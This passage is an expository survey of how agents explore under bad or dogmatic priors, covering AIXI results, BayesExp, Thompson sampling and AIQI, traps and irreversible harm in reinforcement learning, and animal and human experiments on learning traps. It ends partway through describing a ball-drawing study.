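Even if the future after a departure were perfect under the ordinary mixture, departing would be worth at most 0.091. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects π to bring more than a tenth of the maximum. In general, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. This proves Leike and Hutter's theorem that π's action is the only optimal one as long as v is greater than ε. The agent will depart only if the value it expects from π falls to ε or below.

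A much smaller probability of punishment is enough to deter the agent when it expects a high value from π. If the agent assigns probability q to being permanently punished for departing from π, departing is worth at most 1 − q. An agent that expects 0.8 from π will therefore never depart if q is 25%, since departing is worth at most 0.75.

An agent with a dogmatic prior can stay forever in any loop of states, or on any arm of a bandit, that gives it a modest reward. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π, the policy its prior favors, gets only every third digit right, the agent earns a third of the maximum and keeps following π, although guessing at random would earn it half.

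This result also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior. They also proved that if the measure uses a suitable prior, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

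### Finite lifetimes and the indifference prior

The theorem becomes stronger if the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, m. It can then encounter only finitely many histories, so π has a lowest value among them. If ε is below that value, the agent never has a reason to depart from π. So for every policy, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one for the agent's whole lifetime. Without knowing the prior, we therefore can't predict anything about what such an agent will do from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal.

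Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* instead makes every policy equally good. As an example, consider a machine with two buttons and a hidden list of m coin flips. At each step, the next flip decides whether the buttons keep their usual functions or swap them. The agent cannot gain by choosing one button over the other, because each is equally likely to do either job. Learning the result of the last flip does not help, because the next flip is independent of it. The indifference prior scrambles every environment in this way. For the first m steps, what the agent sees does not depend on what it does, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

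This construction is more fragile than the dogmatic prior because the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. An agent that lives longer than m steps is no longer indifferent. Leike and Hutter call the programming language it relies on unnatural, because every program in that language is longer than m bits.

### Would a more natural prior escape?

Leike and Hutter designed the dogmatic prior to produce this failure, so one might object that nobody would choose it by accident. They agreed that the priors in their proofs are unnatural and looked for a principle that would exclude them. One candidate is to require that the language behind the prior be close to a standard language, meaning that a short program can translate between the two. But the dogmatic prior meets this requirement. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up,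 which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, which is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. The requirement also doesn't specify which language should count as standard. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find a natural universal machine and also failed.

A second solution is to narrow the set of environments. In an *ergodic* Markov decision process, the agent eventually returns to its starting state whatever policy it follows, so it can't get stuck in a hell. Hutter proved in 2005 that a Bayes-optimal agent with a prior over only such processes learns to act optimally. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this proof also needs the agent's effective horizon to keep growing. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps that contain nearly all the weight the agent gives to the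 future. Thoroughly exploring a finite ergodic process takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible fraction of the horizon as the horizon grows.

With a constant discount factor, the effective horizon stays the same. For γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps always contain 99% of the discount weight. Leike notes that an agent with a bounded horizon can get locked into a dogmatic prior even in ergodic processes. Rothschild's shop shows the milder failure. It faces a bandit problem with no traps, but its horizon never grows, so it can stop learning too early.

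Choosing a sensible prior over all computable environments does not avoid the problem. Laurent Orseau had already proved, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that for every prior that gives positive weight to all of these environments, there is at least one in which the Bayes-optimal agent falls permanently short of the best policy.

In the proof Leike presents, the agent is in an environment μ where it can stay where it is and earn 1/2 per step, or walk down a corridor that pays nothing and leads back to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent sets out, so a trip beginning at time t is worth at most 1/t in total. Suppose the agent takes such trips infinitely often. A Bayesian agent's forecasts of the results of its own behaviour become accurate in the long run, so when it sets out on a late trip it must expect almost no reward.

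However, μ fits all the evidence perfectly, so its posterior probability never falls below its prior probability w. Staying earns 1/2 per step in μ, so the agent always expects at least w/2 from its best plan. It cannot follow its best plan and also expect almost nothing, so it must stop taking trips after some time t₀. A second environment could behave like μ until t₀ and then change so that the corridor leads to a reward of 1 per step. The agent would never find out, and it would fall short of the best policy by 1/2 forever.

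Orseau called this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its present policy is good enough that further exploration is unlikely to be worthwhile. The theorem is much less alarming than the dogmatic prior, under which the agent misses almost everything outside its fixed policy. The theorem guarantees one missed opportunity in an environment built for the purpose, and it doesn't estimate how often an agent with a reasonable prior would miss something important. A natural prior might prevent the failure caused by the dogmatic prior, but no prior over all computable environments rules out a permanent mistake.

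### Agents with extra exploration

If no prior is enough, one can change the decision rule. The usual goal is *asymptotic optimality*, which means that in every environment in the class, the difference in value between the best policy from the current time onward and the agent's own policy tends to zero over time. Unlike Bayes-optimality, this standard doesn't depend on the prior.

Leike explains that exploration is demanding because a path that led nowhere yesterday may lead somewhere today, so the agent can never stop checking. Each check must also last for an entire effective horizon, because the reward may lie at the end of a long path.

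BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates at each decision point the most information it could expect to gain over its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, the agent spends the whole horizon gathering information. If not, it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties. A dogmatic prior cannot prevent this, because the agent ignores expected reward while it gathers information.

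In Leike's version of Thompson sampling for general environments, the agent keeps each hypothesis it draws for an effective horizon. He proved that the expected shortfall tends to zero. He explains informally that an agent that draws an overly optimistic environment collects less reward than it predicted, and so learns that it was wrong. Acting on an overly pessimistic environment may teach it nothing, but the agent also keeps drawing environments close to the true one, and it then earns more reward than it would if the pessimistic environments were true.

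This is how Thompson sampling escapes a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, about one draw in ten comes from the environments without the punishment. If the best policy for the drawn environment departs from π, the agent departs too, and the first reward above zero proves that the punishment does not exist. If the punishment is real, departing from π ruins the agent.

Extra exploration can also reduce reward when no action is dangerous. Leike describes a bandit with one arm that always gives a reward slightly below 1 and a hundred others, of which one gives exactly 1 and the rest give nothing. If the first arm gives 0.999 and the agent has a hundred pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with that arm and loses 0.1 in total compared with always pulling the best arm. An agent using Thompson sampling tries the other arms in search of the best one and loses about 50.

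The most recent addition is an agent called AIQI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that it comes within any chosen distance of optimal behaviour in general environments. Unlike AIXI, which plans with a model of its environment, AIQI directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, given its own behaviour, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It acts at random in a small, fixed fraction of steps.

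| Agent | Source of exploration | Long-run guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Only what its prior makes worthwhile | None that holds for every prior | |
| BayesExp | Periods of pure information-gathering | Shortfall averaged over time tends to zero | Effective horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Random draws from the posterior | Expected shortfall tends to zero | True environment has positive prior probability |
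| AIQI | Random actions at a fixed rate | Shortfall eventually stays within about ε | Hypotheses include the true distribution of its own rewards |

AIQI's guarantee depends on its random actions. Kim and Lee cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that no agent without randomness, including AIXI, can achieve the same guarantee for any ε below 1/4. The original proof that Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own behaviour, becomes optimal relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. Their version of the agent sometimes acts at random and does not need those assumptions. The new work adds to the list of agents that overcome a bad prior, but AIXI still has no such guarantee.

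Kim and Lee also prove that, in the long run, AIQI's behaviour is close to Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives some weight to every environment in the class. Once an agent has explored enough, even a Bayesian with a poor prior and the same history would have little to gain by acting differently. A poor prior does its lasting damage by keeping the agent from exploring that much.

None of these guarantees includes a useful time limit. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Kim and Lee's theorem limits random actions to one step in 10,000. At that rate, an agent with two actions takes the one that looks worse about once in 20,000 steps. If reaching a reward required five such actions in a row, the agent would succeed about once in 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

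## What changes when an experiment can do irreversible harm?

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and AIQI overcome a bad prior because they keep trying actions that look inferior. In a bandit problem, each such trial loses at most one round's reward, so an agent with a long future can bear many of them. In other environments, an action can lead into a *trap*, a situation that permanently lowers the reward the agent can reach. For a commuter trying a new road, an unmarked drop at the end is a trap because driving over it would lose her every later morning, whereas arriving late loses only one.

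*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the distinction between recoverable mistakes and traps precise by letting the discount factor approach 1, so that the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. In that limit, losing a few steps' reward does not change the value the agent can still achieve. An action leads into a trap if it lowers this value even in the limit.

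### Guarantees that assume recovery

Most proofs that an algorithm has low regret assume there are no traps, because no algorithm can do well in every environment that might contain them. Kosoy shows this with two possible worlds. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 every time, while action b moves the agent to a state that gives 0 forever. In the second, a and b are swapped. The agent has no other actions, so its first move could trap it permanently. If it picks a with probability x, its chance of being trapped is 1 − x in the first world and x in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one world it has at least a 50% chance of losing almost all its reward.

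A Bayesian agent still has a best action here. If its prior assigns 90% probability to the world where b is the trap, it picks a. But whether it avoids the trap depends on its prior, and no evidence can correct that prior in time.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classify the assumptions that theorists use to avoid it. The most common is that the agent can recover from any error. Some theorists assume that the agent returns to its starting state at regular intervals, and some that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has already ruined itself can still count as a success. A smaller group gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of catastrophic actions or one safe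 policy. In a few papers, the agent can ask a mentor for help.

It is reasonable to assume that a program learning a video game can recover from its mistakes, because it can start again after losing. Kosoy gives surgery and spacecraft control as examples where this assumption fails, if no simulation is close enough to the real task to train in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter warn in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an algorithm that relies on recovery may fail completely without it, whereas an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another.

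### The two-arm problem with a trap

A variant of the earlier two-arm problem shows how a trap affects the value of an experiment. The familiar arm still pays 1/2 on every pull. With probability p, the untried arm still pays 1 on every pull. With probability q, it is a trap, and pulling it once makes every arm pay 0 forever. Otherwise, it pays 0 and does no harm.

With T pulls left, staying with the familiar arm brings T/2. Trying the new arm brings T if it is good, (T − 1)/2 if it is merely worthless, and nothing if it is a trap. It is therefore the better choice when

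pT + (1 − p − q)(T − 1)/2 > T/2.

Doubling both sides and gathering the terms in p gives p(T + 1) > 1 + q(T − 1), or

p > (1 + q(T − 1))/(T + 1).

The table gives the smallest p that justifies the experiment.

| Pulls left | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 |

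On the last pull, q makes no difference because the agent has no future rewards to lose. As the number of remaining pulls grows, the threshold falls towards zero when q = 0, as before, but only towards 0.1 when q = 0.1. Each additional pull adds about half a unit of reward both to what the agent can gain from a good arm and to what it can lose in a trap.

The gain and the loss are equal only because the familiar arm gives a reward of exactly 1/2. If it gave 0.9, a good arm would add 0.1 per pull and a trap would take away 0.9, so over a long horizon p would have to be more than nine times q for the experiment to be worth running. An agent that is already doing well should therefore accept much less risk of a trap for a chance to do better.

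Suppose two agents have a hundred pulls left and both give the untried arm a 5% chance of being good. The first is certain that the arm is not a trap. It expects 52.0 from trying the arm and 50 from leaving it alone, so it tries it. The second puts q, the probability of a trap, at 10%. It expects only 47.1 from trying the arm, so it leaves it alone. Both agents are Bayes-optimal and want the same thing, but any q above about 4% is enough to make leaving the arm alone the better choice.

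The two agents cannot settle by experience whether the arm is a trap. The cautious agent never tries the arm, so it never finds out if the arm is harmless, just like an agent with a dogmatic prior. The confident agent tries it and, if it is a trap, finds out only after the irreversible harm is done, when the knowledge is no longer useful.

Some of the other decision rules don't depend on q. UCB1 starts by trying every arm once, including the trap, and Thompson sampling pulls the new arm with probability p in each round. With p = 0.05, Thompson sampling has a 99% chance of pulling that arm within a hundred rounds.

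### Why guaranteed learning leads to destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to try everything, including whatever can destroy it. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall against the best policy from its current position always tends to zero.

Suppose a robot keeps returning to the top of a staircase, and each time it rolls off the top step, it has at least a 1% chance of destroying itself. Suppose also that it does this four times and never again. Another computable environment is identical to the real one until the fifth descent, after which the robot receives the maximum reward forever. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the two, so it would behave the same way in both. In the second environment, it would therefore pass up the maximum reward every time it reached the stairs, and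 its shortfall would not tend to zero. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers that environment too.

The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of descents, so the robot must keep rolling off the top step as long as it survives. Its chance of surviving n descents is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 descents and 0.004% for 1,000. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument by induction from single actions to sequences of any length.

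The full theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if three conditions hold:

- The agent keeps returning to some situation that a computer program could recognise from its history.
- From there, a computable course of action lasting a fixed number of steps could bring the event about.
- The probability that it does so stays above some fixed positive number.

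When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause it "incapacitated". That label is an interpretation, not part of the proof. A chess program that cannot destroy itself is not impaired, but a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it had no way to destroy itself.

The theorem also assumes what Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": in the true environment, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value the agent can expect does not approach 1. Otherwise the agent could come to expect nearly the maximum reward and stop exploring, since no environment it imagined could offer much more. The asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020, including BayesExp and Thompson sampling, try everything even without this assumption. The newer AIQI acts at random at a fixed rate forever, so it too would eventually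 do something irreversible, such as rolling down the stairs.

The result is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average over time. For these agents, the event must be accessible from a situation that takes up a positive fraction of the agent's time, not just one that keeps recurring.

Researchers already knew that algorithms with low regret in trap-free environments fall into traps when there are any. Asymptotic optimality is a much more modest aim than low regret. It does not require the agent to avoid traps, and a trapped agent satisfies it easily because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues show that even this modest aim leads agents into traps. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

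Cohen and colleagues also give an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying action 1 at the start is worth at least 0.59 per step, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46 per step, so the agent never tries action 1 again. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of stopping reasonable in a dangerous world, although the previous section treated it as a failure to learn.

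The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent might run for centuries before reaching the fatal experiment. The result also depends on how many kinds of environment the guarantee must cover. One of the paper's authors introduced it in a post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A reader objected in the comments that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so a real agent need not prepare for every computable universe. The author replied that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction.

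Another reader asked why the conclusion was not simply to build Bayes-optimal agents. The author agreed that these agents handle this choice better, but said that how much they explore depends entirely on their prior. The theorem therefore rules out one way of making the prior unimportant.

### The dispute over exploration steps

*Musings on Exploration*, an online essay, discusses the same problem in decision theory. Some theoretical agents have an *exploration step*, a rule that makes them take an action because they were nearly certain they wouldn't. This lets them test beliefs that would otherwise be self-confirming. But the essay argues that if the world contains traps, an agent that explores infinitely often is certain to encounter catastrophe. Its examples of actions not worth exploring include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downwards when close to the ground.

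The essay adds that an agent able to rewrite its own program would probably delete the rule. AIXI, for instance, does worse by its own probabilities when exploration steps are added. One commenter doubted this, because an agent that recognised the steps as useful would have a reason to keep them.

Exploration steps can also produce misleading evidence. In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, an agent gets 1 for crossing a bridge and 0.5 for staying put. But if it crosses as an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts out too pessimistic about crossing will cross only when it explores, so it sees an explosion every time and becomes more pessimistic. The essay nevertheless calls the puzzle an unfair test, since a troll could be adapted to defeat most known exploration methods.

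The essay instead recommends the rule that Bayes-adaptive agents already follow. This leaves the problem of the dogmatic prior, but the essay argues that an agent can usually tell real traps from imaginary ones without entering them. Physicists can learn about large nuclear explosions from small tests and models, and a particle collision that might destroy the world would presumably involve laws with detectable effects at lower energies. A trap that gives no other sign requires an extra law of nature that applies to only one action. A prior that favours short programs gives such a law less weight, by a factor of about a million if describing it takes 20 additional bits.

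Such evidence can be valuable. The cautious agent in the two-arm problem, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, refuses to pull the new arm and expects a reward of 50. If it could first learn whether the arm was a trap, it would expect 52.1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2.1 in reward for the answer, or about what four pulls of the familiar arm return.

The penalty on extra laws is less reassuring because it depends on the programming language behind the prior. Leike and Hutter showed that some languages make the punishing environment one of the simplest. Even in an ordinary language, an exception that brings a huge reward may take the same number of bits to describe as one that brings ruin. If so, p and q are equal, and the agent in the two-arm problem leaves the arm alone as long as both are below 1/2.

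One commenter thought the essay underestimated traps. A broad prior includes simple hypotheses that predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then make manipulative predictions. Evidence gathered before that moment cannot distinguish them from the true hypothesis.

The same commenter argued that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how we describe our uncertainty about it. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B has even odds. If these chances are part of the world, A is the right choice and even a perfectly informed agent could do no better. But we can also treat the situation as a mixture of worlds in which each action's result is already fixed. If the two results are independent, there is a 15% chance that A leads to hell and B to heaven. An agent that picks A in such a world walks into a trap that a better-informed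 agent would have avoided.

Its regret has gone from zero to 15% of everything at stake, but its choice and its chance of ending up in hell haven't changed. The commenter concluded that we can't realistically promise an agent that handles every trap, but we can aim for one that acts optimally given our own beliefs. This is a good reason not to judge a cautious agent by its regret alone. But the agent's probabilities still matter just as much. If A leads to hell 60% of the time and the agent's prior puts the chance at 30%, the agent will choose the worse action under either description.

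### Which mistakes in a prior are dangerous

The obvious mistake is to give traps too little weight. Suppose the untried arm has p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, but the agent believes q is zero. With a hundred pulls left, it tries the arm and collects 47.1 on average instead of 50. An agent that makes the opposite error and fears a trap when there is none collects 50 instead of 52.0. The average losses are similar, but the overconfident agent has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. Such risks also accumulate. An agent that tries a hundred unrelated actions, each with a 1% chance of being a trap, has a 63% chance of ending up in one.

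Too much optimism about unknown actions can do the same damage even when the agent judges the danger correctly. If q is 0.1 and the agent puts p at 0.2 when the right figure is 0.01, it pulls the arm and collects 45.1 on average instead of 50. In an ordinary bandit problem this optimism is useful because it makes the agent try things, and a few poor results correct it. Here, irreversible harm may occur before the agent can correct its estimate.

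A prior can also lead an agent to treat different actions as alike. Suppose an agent believes that all arms share one unknown chance of being a trap, starts with a uniform prior over that chance, and then watches others try 23 arms without harm. It now estimates a 1/25 chance that the next arm is a trap, which is just low enough to justify pulling an arm with a 5% chance of being good. But if the next arm is of a different kind, the 23 harmless trials are no evidence about it. The mushroom-eating agent described earlier benefited from assuming that similar mushrooms were similarly edible, but the same assumption could have killed it if a deadly species had looked like an edible one.

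Plaut and colleagues deal with this by assuming that what an agent learns in one state applies less reliably to another the more the two states differ. Without any such transfer, an agent could learn nothing about a large nuclear test from a small one, and it would have to either refuse every new action or discover each danger by experiencing it.

An agent that overestimates danger usually only misses out on some reward, but the mistake can be fatal if its familiar course of action is leading to disaster. Suppose the familiar arm will stop giving rewards after five more pulls, while a good new arm would give them for all hundred. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the agent's expected reward is 2.5 if it stays and 6.7 if it tries the new arm, so it should now run the experiment that it was right to refuse before.

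## Do animals that expect danger explore less?

In the two-arm problem, an agent avoids the new arm if it suspects a trap and tries it if it rules one out. Mice differ in much the same way when they meet an unfamiliar object. Akiti and colleagues (2022) placed a new object, which was harmless and gave no reward, near one corner of an arena that their mice already knew. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen, Dayan and Langdon, 2025) fits a Bayes-adaptive model to the behaviour of 26 of these mice.

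A visit began when a mouse came within 7 cm of the object. In a *cautious approach*, the mouse's nose stayed closer to the object than its tail was for the whole visit. In a *confident approach*, its tail was closer at some point. All the mice began with cautious approaches, but their behavior then diverged.

| Group | Mice | Visits over time |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Cautious, then confident and frequent, then confident but less frequent |
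| Intermediate | 5 | Cautious, then confident, with no later decline |
| Timid | 9 | Cautious throughout, and usually less frequent later |

### A model with an imaginary predator

In the model, a mouse decides when to leave its nest, how to approach an object, and whether to stay there for two, three or four turns. It believes a predator may detect it at the object. With a confident approach, the mouse learns more about the object but is less likely to escape.

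The *hazard function* gives the probability h_τ that a predator detects a mouse that has stayed for τ turns:

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_τ).

Here θ_j is the risk that turn j adds, and θ₁ is zero. The mouse does not know the other risks, so it has a beta prior for each. If we count each safe visit as one observation, a safe visit of τ turns adds one to β in the prior for each unknown risk up to θ_τ and leaves the later priors unchanged.

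For example, two mice might both expect θ₂ to be 0.25 and θ₃ and θ₄ to be 0.2. The first is unsure, with α = 1 and β = 3 for θ₂, while the second is much more certain, with α = 25 and β = 75. The table shows their estimates after ten safe visits of two turns each.

| Turns at the object | Hazard at the start | Unsure mouse, after ten visits | Certain mouse, after ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
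| 3 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Short visits make longer ones look safer, because a mouse that stays four turns also has to get through the second. But they provide no evidence about the third and fourth turns, so even after a thousand two-turn visits, neither mouse's estimated risk for four turns could fall below 0.36. The unsure mouse may soon find a longer visit worthwhile. If it has α = 1 and β = 4 for θ₃ and θ₄, ten safe four-turn visits will then lower its estimate to 0.17.

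The fitted priors followed this pattern. The average estimate of θ₂ was similar in all three groups, at 0.22 for brave mice, 0.26 for intermediate mice and 0.28 for timid mice. The larger difference was that timid mice expected the risk to rise steeply on longer visits and were more certain of it.

### How timid mice keep themselves from learning

In the model, the mice approach the object only because they receive an informational reward for doing so. Each mouse starts with a certain amount of interest in the object, which falls while the mouse is near it and slowly recovers. A confident approach uses up this interest faster and brings more reward per turn.

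A fully Bayes-adaptive agent would not need this bonus, but Shen and colleagues used it because calculating the value of information about possible rewards would have been too demanding. The model does account for how its beliefs about the hazard will change, but it plans only five steps ahead, which covers a single visit. It therefore probably undervalues what a safe visit makes possible later.

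A brave mouse lowers its estimate of the hazard faster than it loses interest in the object. It makes longer, confident visits until its interest fades, and then visits less often. A timid mouse loses interest while its estimate of the hazard is still high. Its visits stay short and become rarer, so it gathers little evidence that the object is harmless. Shen and colleagues call this *self-censoring*.

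Self-censoring is less absolute than the lock-in that a dogmatic prior causes. Timid mice kept returning, and nothing bad happened to them. In the model, they return because the stock refills. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach confidently, although this could take a very long time. Akiti's experiment was too short to test this.

### Pessimism or risk aversion?

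The model also lets mice differ in how much they dislike risk. Each mouse maximises its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction c of possible outcomes. With c = 1, this is the expected value. A smaller c makes the mouse more risk-averse.

Suppose a visit is worth 2 if it goes well and −10 if a predator catches the mouse, and the chance of being caught is 10%. A mouse with c = 1 values the visit at 0.8 and goes. A mouse with c = 0.5 considers only the worse half of the possibilities, and it is caught in a fifth of those, so it values the visit at −0.4 and stays away. A mouse with c = 1 that believes the chance of being caught is 20% also values the visit at −0.4. When there is one good and one bad outcome, halving c has the same effect as doubling the probability of the bad one, up to a maximum of 100%.

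Shen and colleagues could not tell from their data whether risk aversion or a pessimistic prior explained the mice's behaviour. They could reproduce a mouse's behaviour either with more risk aversion and a more optimistic prior, or with less risk aversion and a more pessimistic prior. A version of the model with no risk aversion fitted the full range of behaviour equally well.

When all the mice instead shared one prior and differed only in risk aversion, the model could not reproduce mice whose visits lengthened from two turns to three but never to four. This is only weak evidence that priors matter, because the prior has six adjustable numbers and risk aversion has only one. With nine adjustable numbers per mouse and only four or five summary statistics to fit, some ambiguity was unavoidable.

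Nine other mice met a familiar object in an arena where they had not seen it before. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. The model's hazard estimates for these nine were lower and more certain than for brave mice facing a new object, as expected if experience had changed their beliefs. However, the model also estimated that they were less risk-averse, which is odd if risk aversion is a stable trait. Some of this apparent difference in preference may actually be a change in belief.

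To tell pessimism from risk aversion, Shen and colleagues suggest testing animals in a series of environments, because risk aversion still affects behaviour after learning is complete. The danger would have to be real but small, such as an occasional puff of air, because both kinds of mouse would approach an object they had learned was harmless. Every mouse would also need enough experience to learn how often the danger occurred. If the true danger in the example were 10%, the pessimistic mouse would lower its estimate from 20% to 10% and start to approach, while the risk-averse mouse would still value a visit at −0.4 and stay away.

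Animals with good reason to expect danger do not always explore less. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which fish from waters with many predators inspected predators more often than other fish did, but kept further away and approached in larger shoals. Information about a predator may be more useful to these fish, and they can reduce the risk of getting it.

### Learning traps in people

A learner can also come to avoid a good option without starting out pessimistic or disliking risk. If its first result is bad, it may never try the option again, like the greedy agents described earlier. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the *hot stove effect*. A learner whose first result is lucky keeps choosing the option, so its estimate moves towards the true average.

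Experience therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that choose an option less often when it seems worse but don't avoid it completely. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes learners stick with bad options for longer.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, study *learning traps*, which are false beliefs that remain stable despite extensive experience. These are different from the irreversible traps of the previous section. In their task, participants saw pictures of bees and decided whether to harvest honey from each one. The bees varied in four features, such as number of legs (two or six) and body pattern (striped or spotted). A combination of two features marked a bee as dangerous. Participants lost 3 points for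 harvesting from a dangerous bee and gained 1 for harvesting from a friendly one.

Four of the 16 possible bees were dangerous. Someone who knew the rule would earn 12 points from a full set, while someone who avoided all six-legged bees because some of them stung would earn only 8 and never find out that half of them were friendly. When participants saw results only for the bees they harvested, fewer than 25% learned the full rule. Most learned it when they also saw whether the bees they avoided were friendly.

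Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, repeated the task with 215 adults and found the same trap. They also tried a version with the payoffs reversed, so that three-quarters of the bees took away 1 point and the rest gave 3. Participants who saw results only for harvested bees did much better in this version. By the final test, their odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as in the original version.

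Li and colleagues attribute this to people's extra attention to losses. But reversing the payoffs also changed whether people would see evidence against a mistaken rule. In the original version, a person who avoids all six-legged bees harvests only friendly ones and gets no sign that the rule is wrong. In the reversed version, a person who harvests from all six-legged bees loses a point on half of them, which is direct evidence against the rule.

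A second experiment, with 198 adults, tested whether people fell into the trap because they misjudged how many bees were dangerous. At the final test, 17% of participants in the original version used the full rule, compared with 28% of those told the true proportions, but the information had no significant effect at that stage. Correcting a person's prior about how many bees are dangerous may not help much if the person also expects a single feature to be enough.

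Children may be less prone to such traps. According to *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its structure better.

### Different priors for gains and losses

One experiment on people pitted a prior against a preference. Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, had participants choose between two slot machines that either added or subtracted points. In some games, participants had to play one machine once and the other three times before getting either one free choice or six. The analysis covered 34 people.

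Participants chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left, as they should if they wanted information. They also chose it more often when losing points than when gaining them. This second difference did not depend on how many choices remained, so a greater desire for information could not explain it.

People tend to avoid uncertainty about gains and seek it for losses. Prospect Theory, a well-known account of decisions under risk, explains this as a preference. Krueger and colleagues proposed that people instead have an optimistic prior for losses and a pessimistic one for gains. Suppose a person expects to lose 30 points per play and gives that expectation as much weight as one actual play. They have played one machine once and another three times, and both have lost an average of 60 points per play. Their estimate is −45 for the first machine and −52.5 for the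 second, so the less familiar machine looks better by 7.5 points. If both had lost an average of 40, it would look better by only 2.5.

The prior therefore predicts that people will be drawn more strongly to the less familiar machine when losses are large, and Prospect Theory predicts the opposite. Participants behaved as the prior predicted. The prior also predicts that people will avoid the less familiar machine more when gains are large, and the results pointed that way, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). Krueger and colleagues inferred the priors from participants' choices and did not ask them what they expected. Even so, their design could distinguish between the two explanations, which the mouse data could not do, because the explanations predicted opposite behaviour.

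### Missing evidence and misread evidence

Timid mice and people who avoid friendly bees keep their false beliefs because they do not gather evidence against them. A *trapped prior* is a belief that persists even when the learner encounters such evidence, because the belief distorts how the learner perceives it. For example, someone with a phobia may spend an hour with a calm dog, experience every movement as a threat and leave more afraid. This explanation of why some fears persist is still a hypothesis.

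Bayes' rule alone would not produce this result. Suppose a person remembers 99 dangerous dogs out of 100 and then meets one that wags its tail, and that safe dogs are four times as likely as dangerous dogs to do this. The chance that this dog is dangerous falls from 99% to about 96%. If the person counts it as 0.96 of a dangerous dog, the estimate for dogs in general falls to 98.97%. But if the person remembers it as another dangerous dog, the estimate rises to 99.01%. The person has then used the prior twice, first to judge the dog and again by treating that judgement as a new observation.

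In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) found a false belief that lasted even though people kept gathering evidence. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. They first saw twelve draws from one bag and four from the other, which led them on average to believe that the bags differed. They then made 84 free choices. In one experiment, with 301 people, each ball either cost money or did nothing.

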